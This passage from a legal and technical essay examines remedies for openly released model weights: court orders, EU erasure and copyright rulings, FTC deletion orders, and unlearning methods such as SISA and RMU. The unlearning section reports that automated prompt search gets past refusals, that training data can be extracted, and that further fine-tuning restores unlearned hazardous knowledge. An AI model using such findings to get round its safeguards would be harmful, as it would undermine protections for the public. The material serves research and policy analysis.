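The developers mainly argued that they had no such control. They said they belonged to a large, changing and unorganised group of contributors, and that if they published Tulip's patch, miners would refuse to run it or the network would split in two. Tulip replied that miners have no procedure for refusing an update together, and that a miner who ignored one would lose income because most users would no longer recognise its blocks. Tulip also argued that a split would need developers willing to maintain the old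 version, and that those who controlled the code were defendants who would have to obey the court's order.

The judges couldn't settle this factual dispute without a trial. Birss wrote that "if the decentralised governance of bitcoin really is a myth", there was much to be said for the duty.

The case never went to trial because Tulip dropped its claim by a notice dated 16 April 2024, according to Law360's *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024). Wright had long claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. In a separate case in 2024, the High Court found that he was not and that he had forged evidence "on a grand scale", as Wortley reported in *COPA v Wright* (2024). *Tulip* is therefore weak authority. It establishes that a duty to patch is arguable in English law, but the court had to assume the facts, which came from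 a claimant with very little credibility.

### An upgrade key used under a court order

Three weeks after the *Tulip* judgment, the High Court dealt with a case in which who had control was not in dispute. In February 2022 a hacker had stolen 120,000 ether, worth around $325 million, from Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains. Some of the proceeds ended up in an account the hacker managed through Oasis, an Ethereum app run by a private company.

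Oasis had built its app with a proxy contract. Users always call the proxy's address, and the proxy passes their calls to a second contract that the company can replace. Developers often use proxies so that they can fix bugs. Several key holders had to approve any replacement, an arrangement called a multisig.

On 21 February 2023 the court ordered Oasis to take "all necessary steps" to retrieve the assets, according to the company's statement in Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million*. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* describes how Oasis complied. The company added a third party to the multisig, probably the trading firm Jump Crypto, which had a stake in Wormhole. The third party then replaced the contract behind the proxy with a version that let it take the hacker's assets. Oasis's statement does not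 include the court's reasons, so the case is better evidence of what a court can achieve than of the law behind it.

Oasis and Tornado Cash both ran on Ethereum. Nobody had to alter Ethereum's records to recover the money, because the transfer was an ordinary new transaction, valid under the network's rules. The recovery was possible because Oasis had kept an upgrade key, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash had given theirs up. Keeping such a key also carries a risk. Customers of Oasis learned that several keyholders acting together could move their assets, and thieves might later do the same.

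### Removing the link and leaving the page

The three data protection cases come from the EU's Court of Justice, which answers questions of EU law for national courts. The oldest is *Google Spain*, decided in May 2014 under the directive that preceded the GDPR.

In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about the auction of a house belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security contributions. More than ten years later, the notices still appeared in Google searches for his name. He complained to Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper because a ministry had ordered the notices and their publication was lawful. But it told Google to remove the links. Google argued that Costeja González should turn to the publisher, who had put the information online and could take it down.

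The Court of Justice held that Google was itself a controller. It had to remove links from the results for a person's name if that person's rights outweighed the public's interest in finding the page, even if the page was lawful and stayed online. For someone in public life, the person's rights would often not outweigh that interest. The judges reasoned that searching for a name gives anyone a profile of the person that would otherwise be very hard to put together. They also reasoned that people would have little protection if they had to get publishers to erase everything first, because other websites can easily copy a page and EU law doesn't bind all of their owners.

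The remedy is deliberately partial. The newspaper kept its archive, and a search for something other than the name could still lead to the notices. In 2019 the Court ruled in a dispute between Google and the French CNIL that EU law does not require a search engine to remove links from all its versions worldwide. Google had to remove them from its versions for EU countries and discourage users there from getting around the removal.

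### Telling the others

In *Proximus*, decided in October 2022, a customer of the telephone company Telenet asked Proximus to remove his details from its directories. Proximus publishes telephone directories in Belgium using data from telephone companies, including Telenet. It removed the details, but soon afterwards a routine update from Telenet still listed his number as public, and Proximus's system automatically put them back. Proximus had also passed the details on to other directories. The Belgian data protection authority reprimanded Proximus and fined it €20,000, and Proximus appealed.

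The Brussels Court of Appeal asked how far Proximus's duties extended beyond its own directory. The Court of Justice answered that the authority could require Proximus to inform Telenet, which had supplied the data, and the other directories to which Proximus had passed it. Under Article 17(2) GDPR, the authority could also order Proximus to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. Because all these companies relied on a single consent by the customer, he could withdraw it by contacting any one of them.

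Informing Telenet was probably the most useful part, because if Proximus had only deleted its own entry, the next update could have restored it. But Proximus only had to pass on the message, which was easy because it had sent the other directories the data itself.

### Checks before publication

On 1 August 2018 someone posted an advertisement on the Romanian website publi24.ro claiming that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photos and phone number without her consent (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). Russmedia, the company behind the website, removed the advertisement less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, and the copies stayed online. She sued Russmedia, and a Romanian appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether a marketplace has to do more than react quickly.

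The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) held that the operator is responsible for the personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publishing an advertisement, the operator must check whether it contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life, and, if so, whether the advertiser is that person. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person concerned has given explicit consent or another exception in the GDPR applies, according to PwC's *ECJ*. Russmedia could not rely on the rule in the EU's e-commerce directive that protects hosts from liability for what their users post.

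The Court also required the operator to use suitable technical security measures to prevent others from copying the advertisement and publishing it unlawfully, because once sensitive data are on other websites, the person they describe may have no effective way to get them deleted. The operator does not have to guarantee that these measures will work. The Court had already held in 2023, in a case about a hacked tax agency, that a leak does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. A website can obstruct programs that copy its pages in bulk, but it can't reliably stop someone from taking a screenshot.

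Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment goes. The law firm Reed Smith sees a possible shift from removing content on request to preventing its publication. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether the duties are proportionate and workable for small companies and for platforms with large numbers of advertisements. Woods (2025) notes that some commentators doubt whether the judgment extends to other situations. Those doubts seem justified at least for the requirement to check advertisers' identities, which makes more sense for a marketplace than for a discussion forum.

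### How well a common pattern fits

Arranged logically rather than by date, the cases suggest that courts first look for someone who still controls the code or material itself. If no one does, or if that control doesn't extend to the copies, they turn to intermediaries who make the copies easy to find. If that would also be too late, they impose duties that apply before publication.

*Oasis* is the clearest example of a court tying the duty to act to control, since the court found a keyholder and ordered it to act. *Tulip* is another, because the judges made the duty depend on whether the developers really controlled the software. In *Russmedia*, the operator had full control of its own page and removed the material within the hour, but copies remained on other websites, and the Court turned to what the operator should have done earlier.

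*Google Spain* fits this pattern less well. The newspaper fully controlled its archive and could have deleted the notices or hidden them from search engines. The Court turned to the intermediary because the publication was lawful while the search results might not be, so lack of control was only part of the reason. *Proximus* had to contact its supplier as well as the companies further down the chain, which is not quite the same as moving on to intermediaries. *Van Loon* decided that one statute did not cover one kind of program. The court was not choosing whom to order, and it did not look for a substitute.

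The cases also come from three fields (sanctions, fiduciary duties and data protection), and no court has stated the pattern as a rule. The pattern is a reasonable guide to where a claimant would look for a defendant, but not to whether the claimant would win.

### What this could mean for a developer of open weights

None of these six cases involved an AI model, so this part is all inference. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and finds six months later that the model is good at breaking into hospital networks. By then, thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

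The company still controls its official download page, any version it runs on its own servers, and its instructions for users. A court with the necessary legal power could follow the example of the Oasis order and tell the company to take the file down, correct its hosted version and publish a warning. These steps would not change a copy on someone else's computer, because the company has no upgrade key for it.

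The company could hardly rely on *Van Loon* to argue that the weights are beyond the law's reach. The Tornado Cash pools exist once, on Ethereum, and nobody can exclude anyone from using them. Each copy of a model sits on a machine whose owner can delete it or refuse to share it, so a weight file looks much more like something a person can own. The practical problem is that so many people have copies and the authorities don't know who most of them are.

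*Tulip* would be of limited help to the hospitals. The company controls the official repository, as the Bitcoin developers did, and might have to publish a corrected model there, though users could ignore it. But the fiduciary argument depended on bitcoin owners having entrusted their property to the developers. The hospitals have entrusted nothing to the company, so they would need another legal basis, such as negligence.

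By analogy with *Google Spain*, a court could order hosting platforms and search engines to remove the model or links to it, perhaps even if the original release had been lawful. *Proximus* suggests that the company should notify the platforms and any downloaders it can identify. If it required people to register before downloading, it would have a list of them, but not of those who got the file from someone else.

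*Russmedia* is probably the most relevant of the six, because a company has complete control of a model's weights before releasing them. A court could ask what the company tested the model for and whether it should have published the weights. The requirement to prevent copying would be much harder to apply to open weights, because copying is the purpose of an open release, and enforcing the requirement would amount to banning such releases.

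The duty to check is harder to meet for model weights than it was for the advertisement in Russmedia, which any reader could see offered sexual services under a woman's phone number. Nobody can find a hazardous capability by reading a model's weights, and the company in this example may have tested its model carefully and still missed what users found six months later.

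## Deleting data from a trained model: what regulators and courts have decided

A person can use the right to erasure only against someone who holds their data, so the right applies to a model only if its weights contain personal data. If they do, every downloaded copy contains that data too. Since 2024, European data protection authorities have disagreed about whether weights contain personal data, and courts have disagreed in much the same way about whether they contain songs and pictures.

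### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) is the best-known defence of the view that a language model's weights contain no personal data. It explains that software first splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and turns each token into a number. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the same "M" appears in many other words. During training, the model acquires weights that make some continuations likelier than others. After "Mü" it will often choose "ller", but in other contexts it will choose "he" to form "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the commissioner's view, the weights therefore contain only patterns of language and no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

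The legal part of the argument is that a token doesn't relate to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, unlike things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers.

Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce training data, including information about people. The commissioner gives these attacks little weight, because a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and takes no disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, as well as the original training data to tell genuine extracts from invented text. One research team reported costs of only $200, but the commissioner replied that this covered the queries and not the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also break German criminal law.

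On this view, people can demand the correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no rights over the model itself. Data protection law does not apply when a company stores a model on its server, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully. Open-weight models would therefore raise no erasure problem.

The argument about tokens is too broad. A text file also stores "Mia Müller" as characters that mean nothing individually, but it still contains her name. The relevant test is whether someone can recover her name and facts about her from the way the pieces are arranged. The argument about effort is better, but it works mainly for a model on a company's server. Someone who has the weights doesn't have to get past the company's filters, and Mia Müller can recognise her own phone number without access to the nine terabytes of training data.

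### The EDPB's test for anonymity

Five months later the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, took a different view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested, states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights and that encoded information can still relate to a person. A model whose purpose is to give out personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice, can never count as anonymous. For all other models, authorities have to decide case by case whether they are anonymous.

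Under the EDPB's test (paragraph 43), a model is anonymous only if both of the following are insignificantly likely for every person whose data went into the training:

- someone extracts their personal data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The test is strict because it applies to each person separately. If a developer trained a model on data about ten million people and testers could extract the home addresses of fifty, the model would fail the test even if no one could extract data about the rest.

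Extraction is also a matter of probability, which the EDPB takes into account. A language model produces text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The chance that it reproduces a whole passage of n tokens is the product of these:

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

If a model assigns each token in a 100-token passage a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the passage in about 37% of attempts. At 0.9, it does so about once in 38,000 attempts. Ordinary chatbot users would probably never see the less likely passage, but someone with the weights can automate that many attempts or calculate the probability of a suspected passage directly.

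The EDPB says that authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people can attack the public model with unknown methods. It adds that filters on a model's answers may do nothing against a person with direct access to the model, and that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. Anonymity is therefore much harder to prove for open weights, since the developer can't update downloaded copies when researchers discover a new attack.

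The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It regards the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts are reasonably likely in a given application. The same weights might then contain personal data for a newspaper that uses them to research politicians, but not for a factory that uses them to sort orders for spare parts. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *EDPS v Single Resolution Board*, where data could be personal for one holder and not for another. VISCHER's view helps the factory more than the developer, who can't know all the prompts that downloaders will use.

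### What a data protection authority can order

An authority can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the training set. The EDPB says in paragraph 114 that if partial erasure isn't possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole training set, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate. The authority may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider that the developer could retrain the model instead.

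Feasibility can therefore affect which order an authority chooses, although the EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for the breach. The EDPB also suggests that developers let people report when a model reproduces their data, and that developers then look into unlearning techniques. It is a separate question whether those techniques remove the data or only hide it.

If the developer has made the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, even if the training was unlawful. Merely asserting that the model is anonymous isn't enough.

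An order to erase an open-weight model would cover the files that the developer controls. Article 19 of the GDPR might also require the developer to notify companies that use the model, as recipients of the data. If the weights contain personal data, these companies are themselves controllers. The EDPB expects them to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully, and they can hardly ignore a ruling by an authority or court that the training was unlawful. An authority could then act against a company, such as a bank, that kept using the model. But it would have to find each company first, and purely private users are outside the GDPR.

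### Song lyrics in the weights

Copyright law raises the same factual question because it gives authors control over reproductions of their works. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. As MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word without internet access, so they had to come from the model.

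The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Users could retrieve them with prompts as simple as asking for a song's refrain. The court concluded that the weights contained the lyrics in a fixed form, which made them a reproduction. OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified any specific data in the model that made up the lyrics, but the court didn't require this. Knowledge in weights is hard to delete because it has no specific location, but the court still found that the model contained the lyrics.

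OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The court held that a lasting copy from which users can retrieve the text goes beyond what such analysis needs.

In July 2026 the same court extended its reasoning to music in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an AI song generator, over six compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard part of the original but still contain a recognisable copy. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs, but Conventus Law explains that the court had ruled out both chance and leading prompts, so one matching output per work was enough.

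The court found that Suno infringed copyright by offering the model to the public, as well as through the copying inside the model and in its outputs. A developer who lets anyone download the weights arguably offers the model more literally than Suno did. If other courts adopt this reasoning, publishing weights that contain memorised works could infringe copyright even before anyone prompts the model for them.

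OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### The opposite answer in London

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Getty, a picture agency, withdrew its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It continued to claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country.

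Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. In a passage quoted by the European legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, she found that the weights store none of the copyright works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model learnt in training.

This must be right for most pictures. The developers of an early version of Stable Diffusion trained it on roughly two billion pictures, and the resulting file was about four gigabytes. That is two bytes per picture, about enough to store two letters of text. But this is only an average, and a model may well memorise a picture that occurs hundreds of times in the training data.

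The two courts also disagree less than it seems, because they heard different arguments. Getty argued that the model counted as an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed its copyright. The law firm William Fry points out that Getty never said the model was itself a copy or stored any of its pictures. The London judgment is therefore weak evidence against memorisation, which was central to GEMA's case.

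The appeal probably won't resolve this either, because Getty could win without showing that the weights contain any pictures. In December 2025 Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and it maintains that the term doesn't require anyone to have made an actual copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

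### How easy extraction has to be

It makes more sense to ask whether a model contains a particular work than to ask about the model as a whole. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) proposes that a model has memorised a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. The copy is there from training onwards, whether or not a user ever asks for it. Under this definition the nine lyrics are in OpenAI's model, but it doesn't follow that every other song in the training data is.

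Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to be more practical in the more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. They predict that courts will find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law.

Data protection law may set a lower threshold than copyright law, so the same weights could hold personal data without holding a copy in copyright's sense. Of the two 100-token passages above, the one that comes out in 37% of attempts would count as a copy under their approach. The one that comes out once in 38,000 attempts probably would not, but it could still make the model fail the EDPB's test if it contained someone's medical history.

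The Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. The Munich court did not refer the OpenAI case to it, partly because a Hungarian case about Google's Gemini chatbot, *Like Company*, was already pending there, according to IRIS Merlin. But on 3 November 2026 the Advocate General, who advises the Court, recommended that it reject the questions about training. His reasons, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), are that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the Hungarian publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of them, which is what the publisher's right covers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, still discusses the trained model, but he calls the questions hypothetical and reserves the right to refine some of his views in later cases.

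The Munich reasoning would also fit dangerous text that a model can recite, such as a published laboratory protocol. It fits a capability like finding software flaws much less well, because a model can find flaws in a program written after its training, and a court would then have no original to compare with the output.

### American orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided the question of what a model contains. It has required companies to destroy models because of the data they used to make them:

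| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data from users who had not consented, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
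| Rite Aid (2023) | The pharmacy chain's facial recognition wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images and any algorithms developed with them |

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained by breaking the law. The FTC only had to show that Everalbum had developed its models with the photos, not that the models stored any faces. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that resisted.

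A deletion order can remove every copy of a model only if the company holds them all or knows who does. Everalbum could delete the files on its own servers. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images and algorithms, which it could do because it knew who had received them. If Everalbum had published its weights, the order would still have punished the company by taking away its model, but it would have done little for the people in the photos, because it wouldn't have bound strangers who had downloaded the file.

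The remedy would also not cover most hazardous capabilities, even in models kept on a company's own servers. The FTC can impose it only if the company broke the law in how it obtained or used the data, but a model can learn to break into computer networks from text that its developer collected lawfully.

### Sensitive data and the ruling on Meta

Article 9 GDPR forbids processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless a specific exception applies. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in another case about Meta, that this ban can cover an entire dataset. As the EDPB notes in its opinion, the ban covers the whole dataset if a company collects the data in bulk, can't separate out the sensitive items when collecting them, and has at least one sensitive item that no exception covers. Any large collection of text from the web includes information about someone's health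 or religion. On a strict reading, training a language model on such text would nearly always be unlawful in the EU.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. After the summary examination usual in urgent cases, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training, and noted that users could object or make their posts private. Where posts contained sensitive data about other people, it held that the ban on processing such data took effect only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. The EU's Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about search engines.

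A search engine can remove a link whenever someone asks. Meta can remove a post from its training data before training begins, but someone who learns a year later that their post was used would need it removed from the weights. Meta had already published the weights of several Llama models. If it did the same with a model trained on these posts, it could no longer remove a post from other people's copies. The consumer organisation's application challenged the training, so the case is of limited use as a precedent for the release of a finished model.

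### The proposed Article 9(5)

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an explicit exception for AI as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. A company could process sensitive data that ended up in its training data or model unintentionally, on conditions set out in a new Article 9(5) of the GDPR:

1. It must take appropriate measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data.
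2. If it finds such data anyway, in its datasets or in the model, it must remove them.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must keep the data out of the model's outputs and must not let third parties have them. This protection has to be effective and prompt.

Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot will reveal a named man's HIV diagnosis. Retraining the model would cost millions, so the company installs a filter that blocks the answer. This resembles destroying the key to an encrypted ledger entry, because the data are still there but nobody outside the company can get at them. The Commission would thus accept difficulty as a reason not to delete the data, provided the company can offer a working substitute.

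A developer who has already published the weights can't offer one, because the filter is separate software that downloaders don't have to use. And if the weights contain the diagnosis, the developer made it available to third parties by publishing them. The developer could go back to the second step and remove the diagnosis at great expense, but that would only correct its own copy and later downloads. The draft has no exception for a developer who can do neither.

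Before publication, the developer can comply by removing the data or not releasing the model. Article 9(5) would therefore make the check before release decisive, much as the Court of Justice did for advertisements in *Russmedia*. It might also discourage careful checks, because the developer has to remove only the data it finds. The duty to take measures beforehand limits this problem but doesn't quite solve it.

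Like the Hamburg commissioner, a developer could still argue that weights contain no personal data and that publishing them discloses nothing. The Commission's wording makes this argument harder and is much closer to the EDPB's position, since it lists the model itself among the places where a company might find sensitive data.

### The critics and the state of the negotiations

Most of the public criticism concerns a companion provision on personal data in general (Article 88c in the Commission's draft, 88bis in the Council's). In *AI* (2026), noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation that Max Schrems leads, argues that companies could assume an overriding legitimate interest whenever they process data "in the context of AI", including decades-old data and data about people who have never been their customers. It adds that the safeguards in the Council's text only refer to duties that already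 exist, and that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

Its claim that companies could do almost anything with the data seems exaggerated, because the right to object would remain. But that right offers little protection once a model's weights have been openly published. Someone who objects after that can keep their data out of the next model, while the data in the published one remain in circulation.

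The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states want to leave the definition of personal data formally unchanged and add rules on pseudonymised data that would make AI training easier. They would allow training on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI provision.

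The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the Council only after that. Until the two agree, the current Article 9 continues to apply.

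## Unlearning: how it works and what recovery tests show

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned something. Exact methods need preparation and a lot of compute. Approximate methods take little compute and make a model fail tests on the unwanted material. Recovery tests measure how much of that material comes back when someone trains the model further or alters it. Results so far suggest that approximate methods mostly hide knowledge and remove little of it.

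### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance. It starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce two different models. This means that nobody can check a deletion by comparing the result with the one model that would have existed without the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare distributions instead, meaning how likely each possible model is. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and later has to unlearn the record of a patient called Anna. The unlearning is exact if, for every possible model,

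P(model after training with Anna's record and unlearning it) = P(model after training without it)

Someone who examined the finished model could then learn nothing about whether Anna's record had ever been in the training data.

The obvious way to achieve this is to retrain from scratch without the record. Researchers often call this the gold standard, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts the term in quotation marks. Retraining guarantees that the deleted record has no influence on the weights, but it doesn't guarantee what the model will say. If a newspaper article in the training data also mentions Anna's diagnosis, the retrained model may still reveal it.

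Approximate unlearning changes the finished model to try to make it similar to a retrained one. Some methods have mathematical proofs of how similar the result is, but Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all of these proofs concern older kinds of models, such as image classifiers. Developers of language models mostly have to rely on tests. In their September 2026 survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues stress that giving the right answers to a finite set of prompts does not make unlearning exact.

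### Retraining only part of the system

Bourtoule and colleagues wanted exact unlearning without the cost of full retraining. Their method, SISA, works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts called shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Feed in the shard's data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. Answer queries by letting all the models vote.
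4. To delete a record, go back to the copy saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder object-recognition task, it handled 39 requests 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

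The gain shrinks because scattered requests soon affect most of the shards. If k requests fall at random on S shards of equal size, the expected number of shards that need retraining is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

For 20 shards, this gives about 7 after eight requests and about 17 after 39.

SISA suits classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, much better than it suits large language models. A language model needs an enormous amount of text, so 20 models each trained on a twentieth of it would probably all be considerably weaker. They would also have to vote on every token of an answer, so anyone who downloaded the system would have to run all 20. If the developer wanted to remove a whole subject, such as virology, it would have to retrain all 20 models anyway, because every shard would contain relevant texts.

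Later methods apply the idea to language models by keeping data in small components added to a finished model. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) mentions S3T and LMEraser as examples. A company can use such components to delete data it added itself, but this doesn't change the large model underneath.

Abdullah X instead kept a detailed log of the training, including the order of the examples and the random seeds. To delete examples, the software goes back to a copy of the model saved before the first of them was used and repeats the rest of the training with their contribution set to zero. In a test on the language model Pythia 2.8B, this removed a random 5% of the examples from a logged stretch of training. The result matched a separately computed reference model in all 2,775,208,960 weights.

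Exact deletion is therefore possible in a fairly large language model, but only if the developer started logging before training. It can still take a lot of computation, because the developer has to repeat the training from the first deleted example onward. If k deleted examples are scattered at random through the training, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. With 99 examples, that means repeating 99% of the training on average.

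### Removing a record and removing a capability

All these exact methods begin with a list of records to delete. In Anna's case the list has one entry, but nobody can write a complete list of the texts from which a model learned to help with a cyberattack. Bogen and colleagues conclude that removal cannot target general patterns that a model has learned across many documents. In their example, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrain, and the model might still draw something that looks like him.

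Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that models can also rebuild a capability from harmless parts. A model that has unlearned how to exploit a software flaw may work it out again from basic programming concepts, which its users want it to keep. Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe, because a model that knows nothing about security flaws may write code that contains them.

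Barez and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not measure how often models rebuild a capability in this way. Their argument is still plausible, and has probably become stronger as models have got better at reasoning. They see privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data. Meeting a request under the right to erasure is therefore easier than removing a hazardous capability, although even one person's data can be spread over many documents.

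### How RMU works

The best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a test of such knowledge that has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge close to what someone would need for a weapon, without publishing anything especially sensitive. Each question has four answers to choose from, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

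Each layer of a language model computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text. Later layers use these activations to compute the answer. RMU makes the activations useless when the text is about a hazardous subject and leaves them unchanged otherwise. It needs examples of both kinds of text. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers related to the test questions as the hazardous texts and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary ones.

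RMU then trains the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in hazardous texts

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens t in ordinary texts

Here h_new is the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer, and h_old is those of an unchanged copy. The vector u is a random direction fixed at the start. The number c sets how far the activations on hazardous text must move in that direction, and α sets the weight of ordinary text.

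Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 5, so the target c·u is (3, 4). A token in a hazardous text has the activations (1, 0). It contributes (1 − 3)² + (0 − 4)² = 20 to the loss, and this contribution falls to zero as training moves the activations to (3, 4). Suppose the same change in the weights also moves a token in a Wikipedia article from (0, 1) to (0, 1.5). The squared distance is only 0.25, but with α = 100 it adds 25 to the loss, which is more than the 20 removed on the hazardous text. The weight changes therefore have to affect hazardous text and hardly anything else. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, one of the models they tested.

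Researchers found that RMU works mainly because it makes the activations on hazardous text unusually large, which later layers can't process properly. The direction of the activations matters little. RMU changes weights in only three layers.

### The scores before and after

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open-weight models. In these 2024 results, MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge, also with four possible answers per question:

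| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge dropped almost to the level of guessing, while scores on general knowledge fell by only one or two points. Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its scores were similar to those on the public test, both before and after unlearning, so RMU had affected more than the published questions.

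The small drop in general knowledge hides larger drops in neighbouring subjects, which students of those subjects would notice. Mixtral's score on ordinary virology questions fell from 50% to 34.3%, and its score on computer security fell from 80% to 58%.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. An automated prompt search needed fewer than 50 steps to get past the original Yi model's refusals, but still produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the unlearned model's activations did little better than chance. Li and colleagues took these results as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But when they trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity texts, its performance returned. They noted that RMU was designed for models on a company's own servers, where the company can apply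 it as the last step, and that it doesn't solve the problem for downloadable weights.

### Why a low score can mean hidden knowledge

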